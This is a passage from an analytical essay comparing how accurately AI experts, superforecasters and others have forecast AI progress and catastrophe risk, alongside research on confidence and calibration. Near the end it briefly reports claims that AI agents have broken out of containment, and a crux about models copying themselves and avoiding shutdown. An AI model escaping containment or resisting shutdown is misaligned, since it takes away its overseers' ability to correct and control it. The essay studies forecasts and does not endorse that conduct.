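The forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives long-range forecasters a fair chance to do well. In 1988 there were 13 forecasters, four of whom specialised in nuclear weapons. In 1997 there were 34, of whom 11 specialised in nuclear weapons and nine in borders and secession. The others in both groups were well-educated generalists. The Brier scores below run from 0 to 1, so they are half what they would be on the tournament's scale.

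| 25 years ahead | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| How often the change happened | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average forecast when it happened | 72% | 37% |
| Specialists' average forecast when it didn't | 9% | 14% |
| Generalists' average forecast when it happened | 52% | 41% |
| Generalists' average forecast when it didn't | 13% | 14% |
| Specialists' Brier score | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Generalists' Brier score | 0.08 | 0.15 |
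| Score for always giving the true base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell with time, but both groups still beat the base rate after 25 years, even though nobody could have known that base rate in advance. Specialists had a clear advantage on nuclear weapons but none on borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political science has fewer reliable principles about when borders change.

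The results also count against the common suspicion that experts exaggerate the dangers they study. When the nuclear specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of getting the bomb, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. They also gave nuclear war an 11% chance within 25 years, compared with the generalists' 18%. In AI the specialists are more worried than the generalists, but given these results, one can't assume that their worry is a professional habit. However, people may enter AI safety because they are already worried.

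The evidence is thin. Every successful prediction of a new nuclear power concerned India, Pakistan or North Korea, so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on three countries. The forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they biased the test by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history." None of the forecasters was a superforecaster, since the title didn't exist until after 2011, and too little time has passed since then to score any superforecaster on a 25-year forecast.

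Such scores can depend heavily on a single event, as the question about nuclear war shows. There was no nuclear war between 1997 and 2022, so the specialists' lower estimates earned them better scores. If one had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 to the generalists' 0.73. We can't tell from the absence of a nuclear war whether the specialists judged the risk better or the world was lucky.

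### How far AI catastrophe lies from the tested range

Superforecasters have shown that they can estimate the probabilities of political and economic events up to about a year ahead more accurately than most people. An AI catastrophe by 2100 differs from those events in subject, time horizon and rarity.

The tournament covered subjects such as a North Korean nuclear test, Greece's credit rating and an outbreak of bird flu in China. Skill carried over from one subject to another, so some of it may well carry over to AI. Kokotajlo thinks the habits of good forecasters look like general ways of finding the truth, but he accepts that the data don't directly test this for advanced AI.

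The difference in time horizon is bigger. In the tournament's first two years, the longest question stayed open for 418 days. A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 covers almost 70 times as long, and about three times as long as the 25-year forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders, the longest scored in that study. The way organisers find superforecasters can't select for skill over such long periods. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe the standard method as starting with thousands of people, asking them at least 100 questions that will resolve in six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%.

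The rarity of the events may matter most, because the dispute is about the difference between two small probabilities. IARPA's questions were chosen so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. The long-range study included rarer events, but forecasters answered in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. On that scale, the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would both have been recorded as zero.

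Testing which of those two estimates is more accurate would require many questions about similarly rare events. Suppose one group gave each of 100 independent dangers a 3% chance of happening, and another gave each a 0.38% chance. The chance of at least one happening would be about 95% if the first group were right and about 32% if the second were, so even 100 questions would be a useful but not decisive test. Neither the tournament nor the long-range study included a test like this, so superforecasters' proven ability to tell a 20% chance from an 80% chance is only weak evidence that 0.38% is closer to the truth than 3%.

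## Who has been more accurate about AI so far?

AI experts have been more accurate than superforecasters on the many forecasts of AI progress that can now be checked. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts have not been more accurate on other subjects. Nobody can score forecasts of AI catastrophe yet, and in the 2022 tournament the people with the best short-range records were neither more nor less worried about AI than everyone else.

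### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* highlights four AI results that surprised both groups. Three were scores on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth came in July 2025, when AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

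| What happened | Probability experts gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave two to four times as much probability to each result, but neither group did well. If we treat Olympiad gold by 2025 as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is 1.67 and the superforecasters' is 1.91, which is close to the worst possible score of 2. The superforecasters were more confident in the wrong answer, in the sense that they gave the more extreme probability.

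These four results amount to fewer than four independent pieces of evidence. Language models improved much faster after 2022 than most people expected, and a forecaster who missed that would probably have missed all four. The institute also singled out these four results as surprising, from a set of 38 questions that included other indicators of AI progress.

Over the full set of questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked in about the bottom 3% of participants.

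Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Assuming no change would have worked very badly for the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which made it slightly more accurate than the no-change rule but not more accurate than the trend rule.

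### Do experts know more, or just expect more change?

Experts were less accurate than superforecasters about climate technology because they were more optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

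Specialists may expect more change in their own field than outsiders do. If so, their forecasts will look better than outsiders' when the field speeds up and worse when it stalls, even if they know nothing useful that outsiders don't. The four AI results fit this explanation fairly well. Experts and superforecasters both thought the QuALITY score was the most likely of the four and Olympiad gold the least likely, so the experts' answers look much like the superforecasters' answers, but with faster progress.

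Superforecasters showed the same tendency in their own specialty, as they were more optimistic than other groups about automated forecasting. AI systems have since roughly caught up with them on ForecastBench, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes how much that means. When the organisers showed GPT-4.5 prediction-market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so it may have been copying them. Good Judgment complains that nobody has checked whether the top systems do the same.

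The nuclear specialists in Tetlock's 25-year study are a counterexample, since they thought nuclear war less likely than the generalists did. Expecting more change can also come from knowing more. Someone who had watched language models improve steadily as developers used more computing power had good reason in 2022 to expect higher scores. Progress sped up in one of the tournament's fields and disappointed in another, so we can't tell from the results whether forecasters expected more change because they knew more or because they were optimistic.

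Experts didn't always underestimate AI in earlier forecasts either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted the dates of 32 milestones, and judged their overall view of the pace "just right". A 2023 Open Philanthropy analysis of Metaculus forecasts found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Whether forecasters seem too cautious therefore depends partly on what is measured.

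### Forecasts made since ChatGPT

Later forecasters had more evidence than the tournament's participants did. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the answers after the year ended.

| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
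| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Most of these forecasters were on the worried side. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines that outperform people at every task would lead to something as bad as human extinction, and half of them expected such machines by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were good, with errors in both directions, but they underestimated revenue by about half and overestimated public concern.

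Some respondents also had help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that the new score was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The 40% in the table therefore looks less impressive, since it depends on people who answered after the jump.

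Within this group, those who expected human-level machines sooner were not better forecasters. On the benchmarks, people who expected them by 2030 averaged −0.014 and people who expected them later averaged +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a difference at least that large 39% of the time. Some people also gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges did, which is close to good calibration, but on revenue only 58% did.

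Benjamin Todd (2026) makes a broader comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Looking back over 18 months, Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Someone who heard a company leader predict a development in six months, and assumed it would take six to 18 months, would have done well.

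Much of Todd's evidence comes from the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025. He predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel, but the score had reached 94% by September. The self-selected forecasters in AI Digest's survey had expected 40% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's figures they passed $100 billion in July.

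Todd has a stake in the conclusion that almost everyone was too cautious. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of falling for company hype. This conclusion helps him answer them, and he chose which forecasts to compare. But he made his LEAP forecasts in advance, and he reports his own mistakes, including a revenue forecast that may prove too high. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

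The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, does well in Todd's comparison. It describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's speed, so a year of predicted change took roughly 18 months. By July 2026 their preliminary figure was 75%, and Todd puts the range at 70–90%.

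Some individual predictions were much further off. The scenario predicted that the top SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual top score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation didn't reach the level predicted for June until October. Lifland and Kokotajlo also admit that they published a graph with an error. The length of coding task that AI could handle grew at 1.04 times the pace of the curve they had meant to draw, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the one they published.

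The 65% is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging across individual predictions gives 75%, but the two writers consider that a worse measure. By any of these figures, the scenario predicted 2025 well, especially compared with most panels. Its most important claim, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence, is still untested because the scenario sets it in 2027.

### Mathematics

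In mathematics, even people who expected fast progress underestimated it. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers asked when AI would be able to solve a famous unsolved problem. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054. The best known of these problems are the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* recounts that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In November AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

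How far off the researchers were depends on exactly what they were predicting. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording from the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* confirms that the questions have stayed almost identical from year to year. The task was to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". A Millennium problem would count, and so would another of similar standing.

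The researchers also predicted when the task would become *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. By that definition, a problem that AI solved in September 2026 was arguably feasible by September 2025, nine months after the survey. The researchers had expected it to take about 30 years.

The condition about human input makes the standard harder to meet. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis among problems resolved "with substantial help from AI systems", so people may also have contributed. The evidence of AI working alone is clearer for less famous problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, AI alone had solved five of the 49 open research problems collected for FrontierMath, and AI and people together had solved another five. But six of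 those ten were in the lowest of the four grades of importance.

A median of 2054 leaves room for an early solution, since someone can give even odds by 2054 and still see a 5% or 10% chance in the next two years. AI Impacts itself also warns that the answers were very rough. In the 2023 round, the researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that AI could solve such a problem by 2050, but even odds that machines would outdo people at *every* task by 2047. The wording also mattered a lot. People who gave probabilities for fixed years put even odds on such machines 34 years away, while people who gave years for fixed probabilities put them only 17 years away. The researchers' 5% median for human extinction comes from the same survey, so it deserves similar caution.

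Other groups expected a solution sooner, but still not this soon. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. According to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, the figure for 2030 was 20%. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035, but that question required AI to solve the problem alone and the solution to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

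The cautious forecasters were right over a shorter period. On the Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 people gave a 1% chance of this happening before July 2025. It didn't happen by that deadline, but fourteen months later an AI system had solved one.

Knowing a lot of mathematics did little to keep people from being surprised by AI's progress in the field. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (August 2025), a paper on using AI in research, called the resolution of major conjectures by AI "a distant prospect". In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to a large batch of open problems, and Proofs and Prompts collected mathematicians' responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). One of them, Tim Santens, wrote that he had thought one result was "complete science fiction".

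One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) did better. In May 2026, after AI had settled an old geometry problem, he bet that AI's progress in mathematics would not level off soon, and that AI would soon solve problems nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked. He turned out to be right within months. Unlike the researchers of December 2024, though, he had just seen an AI proof that he would have recommended to one of the field's best journals.

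### Bold predictions that failed

Bold predictions about AI seem to have done well in mathematics but badly in some other cases. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and four of those had failed.

The oldest of these predictions came from Geoffrey Hinton, an expert on deep learning but not on hospitals. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That figure doesn't show whether software reads scans better than people do, which is what Hinton actually predicted, but anyone who took his advice would have avoided a profession that was short of staff.

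Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 also failed. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrongly forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrongly forecast that AI would soon be writing 90% of code. The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. This success is weaker than it sounds, because Yudkowsky could have made the bet without thinking the event probable, as long as he thought it more likely than Christiano did.

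Company leaders fail often in this ledger, while Todd found them only slightly too fast, because the two use different rules. The ledger fails a prediction when its deadline passes, even if it comes true a few months later. Todd, like the *AI 2027* team, compares the pace of events with the predicted pace, so being half a year late counts only slightly against a forecaster. The deadline rule is more useful to someone who has to plan around a date. Pace is a better guide to whether a forecaster understood where things were heading, but only if the forecaster keeps to one date. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) notes that Musk has predicted AGI "within the next year" for several years running. If AGI does arrive, his latest prediction will look accurate despite the earlier misses.

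Lists of famous predictions are also biased because people choose them after learning how they turned out. Suppose 1,000 people each make a different bold prediction that has a 5% chance of coming true. About 50 of them will be right. Interviewing only those 50 would make bold forecasters seem prescient, while interviewing only the loudest of the other 950 would make them seem ridiculous. To check whether 5% was the right probability, we need all 1,000 predictions, written down in advance.

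Todd writes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who in July 2025 foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but Todd picked him out after the results were known. The 2022 tournament and AI Digest's survey are better evidence because the organisers recorded everyone's answers before anyone knew who would be right.

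Lists of failed bold predictions should include confident claims that AI *won't* do something, but they seldom do. In August, a forecaster checked ten predictions about the year in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). He had expected that AI would not play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, but he judged that he was probably wrong, because Anthropic's Fable model had finished one of the Pokémon games in about 50 hours in June. The superforecasters made a similarly bold prediction when they gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance.

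### From progress to risk

Someone who correctly predicts how quickly AI improves could still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. The tournament offers a rough test of whether the two kinds of judgement are related. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

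The participants who best predicted one another's answers gave lower estimates of risk, but those who best predicted actual events did not. This weakens the sceptics' argument from reciprocal scoring.

The test could easily have missed a real link between accuracy and views on risk. It used only 38 questions, too few to separate skill from luck reliably, and participants who did badly on AI questions could make up for it on questions about hydrogen. People who are good at forecasting AI specifically might still have different views on risk from those who aren't. For now, neither side can claim that the more accurate forecasters agree with it.

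The experts' better record on AI progress is relevant to one part of a risk estimate. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, its probability is the chance that such AI arrives within the forecast period multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. A superforecaster who gave a low figure in 2022 because powerful AI seemed far away now has a good reason to raise it. But the sceptics in the 2023 project already saw a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. Raising that to 100%, with their other views unchanged, would move their median risk estimate from 0.12% to about 0.13%. An earlier arrival would also leave more years for something to go wrong. But most of their disagreement with the concerned group was about what powerful AI would do, and scores on mathematics tests provide little evidence about that.

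A few resolved forecasts are more directly about AI risk. In its survey, AI Digest asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Together, these imply one or two increases, but all three ratings went up. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters mainly underestimated how much a model could help a non-expert with biology, and cites a study in which superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake. The ratings are OpenAI's judgement of what its models could help someone do, so they are evidence about dangerous abilities, not about how often people will use them or whether society can cope.

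The record on society's response is ambiguous so far. Employment and economic output have changed little, as most forecasters expected, which fits the sceptics' view that the world absorbs new technology slowly. But public concern about technology has grown less than AI Digest's respondents expected, which weakens the case for expecting alarmed voters to demand protective laws.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago many computer scientists, himself included, would have said that the time to panic was when AI agents were breaking out of containment and solving Millennium problems. He thinks both have now happened, and he is impatient with people who respond by naming a new test. His complaint is fair to anyone who did set that test, but he is describing from memory what people would have said, and nobody recorded it as a forecast. Proving a hard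 theorem also shows ability, whereas escaping containment is closer to the crux that mattered most in the 2023 project, whether evaluators would find that AI models could copy themselves and avoid being shut down.

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. In one, participants estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters said 1% and the experts 9%, so the answer will be a useful test of their views on timing.

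## Does confidence show that someone knows more?

People who can't check a forecaster's record often assume that a more confident forecaster knows more, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Dan Gardner's *Clear, confident and wrong* describes how Charles Payne of Wall Street Strategies predicted in December 2007 that the second half of 2008 would be fabulous. Those months brought the worst of the global financial crisis. Gardner contrasts Payne's forecast with a tentative one that Mark Carney made as governor of the Bank of Canada, and suspects that many people would find Payne more compelling.

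One failed forecast doesn't discredit the heuristic of trusting the more confident side, because it works if more confident people are right more often. That is true on some subjects but not on others.

### When it makes sense to follow the surer person

Suppose Ann is 95% sure that the answer to a question is yes, Ben is 60% sure that it is no, and a listener has no view. If Ann and Ben are both calibrated and rely on separate evidence, hers favours yes by 19 to 1 and his favours no by 1.5 to 1. The combined odds are about 12.7 to 1 in favour of yes, or 93%, so the listener should side with Ann. But if Ann is right only two-thirds of the time when she says 95%, the probability of yes drops to 57%. If she is right only 55% of the time, the listener should side with Ben.

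Ann therefore has to know her own limits, which is easier for people who regularly find out when they were wrong. According to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, overconfidence depends on the kind of feedback people get on their predictions and how often they get it. Weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether it rained, are particularly well calibrated.

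An adviser also needs a reason to be honest about how sure she is. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes earlier experiments in which advisers earned rewards when the people they advised were right, so exaggerating would have cost them money. The surer advisers tended to be more accurate. But many professional advisers earn money when people follow their advice, whether or not it is good.

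Experts who don't know the answer may guess even when there is a penalty for being wrong. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) mathematically models experts who want to seem competent. Incompetent experts are less likely to have an answer, so admitting ignorance looks bad, while a guess might turn out to be right. In the model, the prospect of someone checking the answers later never leads an uninformed expert to say "I don't know".

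### Experiments with confident advisers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme probabilities than their accuracy justified. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and the last two showed that an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the adviser was.

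Confidence can make a speaker less credible once listeners discover a mistake. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge witnesses who were sure or unsure of their testimony. In one experiment, described in The Psychologist, two witnesses had seen a car accident. People believed the confident witness more at first, but believed the unsure witness more after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from two further experiments that listeners assume confidence is a good sign until they get evidence about whether a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy.

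These witnesses were imaginary, and the listeners had nothing to gain by judging them correctly. Sah and colleagues offered prizes for accuracy. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. An adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body then gave an estimate, and participants could revise their guesses. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. In each group, half of the advisers were right about all of the first five photographs and half were wrong about all five. Participants saw the correct weight after each photograph, and later rated their adviser's credibility on a five-point scale.

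| Adviser's first five answers | 95% confident | 30% confident |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| All wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

The participants had good reason to rate the confident but wrong adviser lowest. A calibrated adviser who says 95% each time has about a 3 in 10 million chance of being wrong five times in a row, compared with about 17% for one who says 30%. The participants were more forgiving of underconfidence. They still gave the accurate but hesitant adviser a high rating, even though a calibrated adviser who says 30% each time has only about a 1 in 400 chance of being right five times in a row.

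A second study, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out if the advice was right. Some saw this for free, some never saw it, and others could give up a lottery ticket to see it. Each photograph could earn them at most two tickets. The table shows how far, on average, participants moved from their first guess towards the adviser's estimate.

| Information about accuracy | Moved towards confident adviser | Moved towards hesitant adviser |
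|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| For a lottery ticket | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

When the information was free, people followed accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones, and the difference in how much they followed confident and hesitant advisers was small enough to be chance. Without the information, they followed accurate and inaccurate advisers equally, and confidence made a large difference. When people had to pay for the information, only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever did, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one, although a confident adviser's mistakes would have been the most revealing. Confidence had no effect on the people who paid, but they had chosen to check, so they may have been less swayed by confidence to begin with.

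Competition seems to make advisers more overconfident. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had volunteers try to sell advice, either in a market with rival advisers or to a single customer each. The advisers were overconfident in both settings, which helped them sell, but they exaggerated more when they had rivals. Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence* describes an experiment by Moore in which people guessed weights for cash over eight rounds and bought advice from one of four volunteers. They could see how confident each adviser was before choosing, and confidence did more to win their trust than past accuracy did.

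### Do surer professionals forecast better?

Students guessing weights from photographs may be easier to fool than people listening to professionals, and more confident professionals might know more. The best data on this come from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks economists every quarter to divide a 100% probability among ranges of possible values for figures such as inflation and economic growth.

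Campbell and Moore analysed 16,559 forecasts made by economists since 1968. The economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, call this error overprecision and distinguish it from overestimating one's performance and from thinking oneself better than others. An overprecise economist is too sure of her figure, whether it is too gloomy or too cheerful. Campbell and Moore found little sign that the economists leaned towards optimism. According to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), they gave priority to results that appeared in both halves of their data, so the pattern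 is unlikely to be a fluke.

The economists were far too sure, but their confidence was still informative. The forecasts they called certain came true almost three times as often as the average forecast. This is probably partly because some forecasts are easier than others. By the last quarter of a year, much of that year's growth has already happened, so any economist can be surer and more accurate than in the first quarter. To find out whether a surer *economist* knows more, we have to compare economists who make the same forecast at the same time.

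Marco Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared economists' certainty with their accuracy, using the survey's forecasts from 1982 to 2022. In Liberty Street Economics' *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024), he reports that when forecasting growth more than about a year ahead, the more certain economists were no more accurate than the less certain ones. Over shorter periods, the more certain economists made smaller errors. The results for inflation were similar, except that certainty and accuracy were still weakly linked at long range.

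Del Negro also checked whether the economists as a group were too sure. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) compares their squared errors with the variance of their forecasts, which measures how widely they spread their probabilities. In forecasts one to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times as large as the variance implied, so a typical error was about 1.4 to 2 times the size the economists expected. In forecasts less than a year ahead, they were slightly too cautious. The margins of error are wide, and the long-range overconfidence about inflation could be due to chance.

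Del Negro found caution in short-range forecasts, while Campbell and Moore found a lot of overconfidence in the same survey, perhaps because they measured it differently. If growth lands just outside the range an economist thought most likely, Campbell and Moore count a miss, while Del Negro records only a small error. Del Negro's method is fairer to an economist who was nearly right, but Campbell and Moore's is closer to how a listener understands someone who claims to be 53% sure.

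Better conditions can almost eliminate overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined three years of forecasts from the project that produced the first superforecasters. Its volunteers received regular scores, and some received an hour of training that warned them about overconfidence. On average, they were 65.4% sure of the answer they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. Among people working alone, the training cut overconfidence from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0. Calibration did not improve further with more years of forecasting experience.

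Even in this group, forecasts made with 100% confidence came true less often (84% of the time) than those made with 95% confidence (90%). The volunteers' ratings of their own expertise on a question had little to do with their accuracy. In the second year, when they ranked themselves against others answering the same question, they placed themselves below the middle on average, so someone can be modest about their own ability and still give probabilities that are slightly too high.

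In some fields, the most confident forecasters are among the least accurate. Deaves, Lei and Schröder found in *Forecaster overconfidence and market survey performance* that the weaker forecasters in a panel on the German stock market made more extreme predictions and gave ranges that were more likely to miss the outcome. Specialist knowledge may not improve accuracy. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, scientists predicted whether repeating an experiment would again give a statistically significant result. They gave a probability of at least 75% in 63% of their forecasts within their own specialty, compared with 51% outside it. Their average Brier score was slightly worse within their specialty (0.61 against 0.52), though that difference could be due to chance.

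### Questions that mislead most people

When people express the confidence they actually feel, the more confident ones are often more accurate, although Sah and colleagues note that the link can be weak or absent. So if two people disagree and we know nothing else about them, siding with the more confident one is a reasonable default. People usually feel confident when all the clues they have noticed support the same answer, and on most questions the clues that come easily to mind support the right one.

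The default of trusting the more confident person fails when the obvious clue is misleading. Suppose two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. One is confident it's Sydney because she has heard of Sydney all her life. The other vaguely remembers that the answer is surprising and hesitantly says Canberra. Trusting the more confident person would give the wrong answer here and with most such pairs, because the misleading clue makes people confident.

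Both sides of the AI debate rely on a clue that could be misleading. The sceptics point to humanity's long survival, and the concerned side points to the species that humans wiped out. We can't tell which clue is misleading from how sure each side feels, because a misleading clue can make people feel as sure as a good one.

### Confidence about AI

People who forecast the risk of an AI catastrophe can't learn from their mistakes in time, and the little feedback they might get is one-sided. If an overconfident pessimist gives extinction by 2035 a 99% chance, people still alive in 2036 will be able to see the mistake, but extinction would leave no one to correct an overconfident sceptic who gave it 0.1%.

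People listening to the AI debate are in much the same position as the participants in Sah and colleagues' study who never learned whether their adviser was right. Those participants moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser, whether the advice was good or bad. It isn't clear which side this habit favours, because these experiments didn't test how people react to tiny probabilities, and a listener may hear 0.1% as careful rather than confident.

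People who have defended a view for years may also have grown surer without learning anything new. Research on eyewitnesses offers a loose parallel. According to Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications*, the psychologists Wixted and Wells found that a witness's confidence is informative when they first identify a suspect, but not after influences such as coaching and repeated identifications. Forecasters have no memory of the event to distort, but an estimate they write down before any discussion is still a better guide to what they privately concluded than one they give after years of public argument.

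Confidence about near-term AI progress is much easier to check, because test scores and revenue figures arrive within months. Forecasters in AI Digest's survey learned within a year that they had been too sure about revenue. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and it did. That miss should lower their credibility on AI progress somewhat, though events with that probability do happen about once in 43 times.

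Forecasters who are well calibrated over a few months may not be over longer periods. The economists in Del Negro's analysis answered the same kind of question about the same economy at every range, but their certainty about growth was a useful guide to their accuracy only three quarters ahead, not two years ahead. So even if someone's confidence about next year's AI benchmarks has been well calibrated in the past, that gives little reason to trust their confidence about extinction by 2100.

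## What makes forecasters hold back or overstate?

An economist who says she is certain and turns out to be wrong may have believed her forecast, but forecasters also have reasons to publish numbers they don't believe. *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences?* quotes the economist Owen Lamont's list of what they may want besides accuracy, including "credibility, shock value, marketability, political power". Some of these aims move forecasts towards the consensus and others move them away from it. Most of the evidence comes from forecasts of economic growth and company profits, so applying it to AI risk involves some guesswork.

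### The pull towards the consensus

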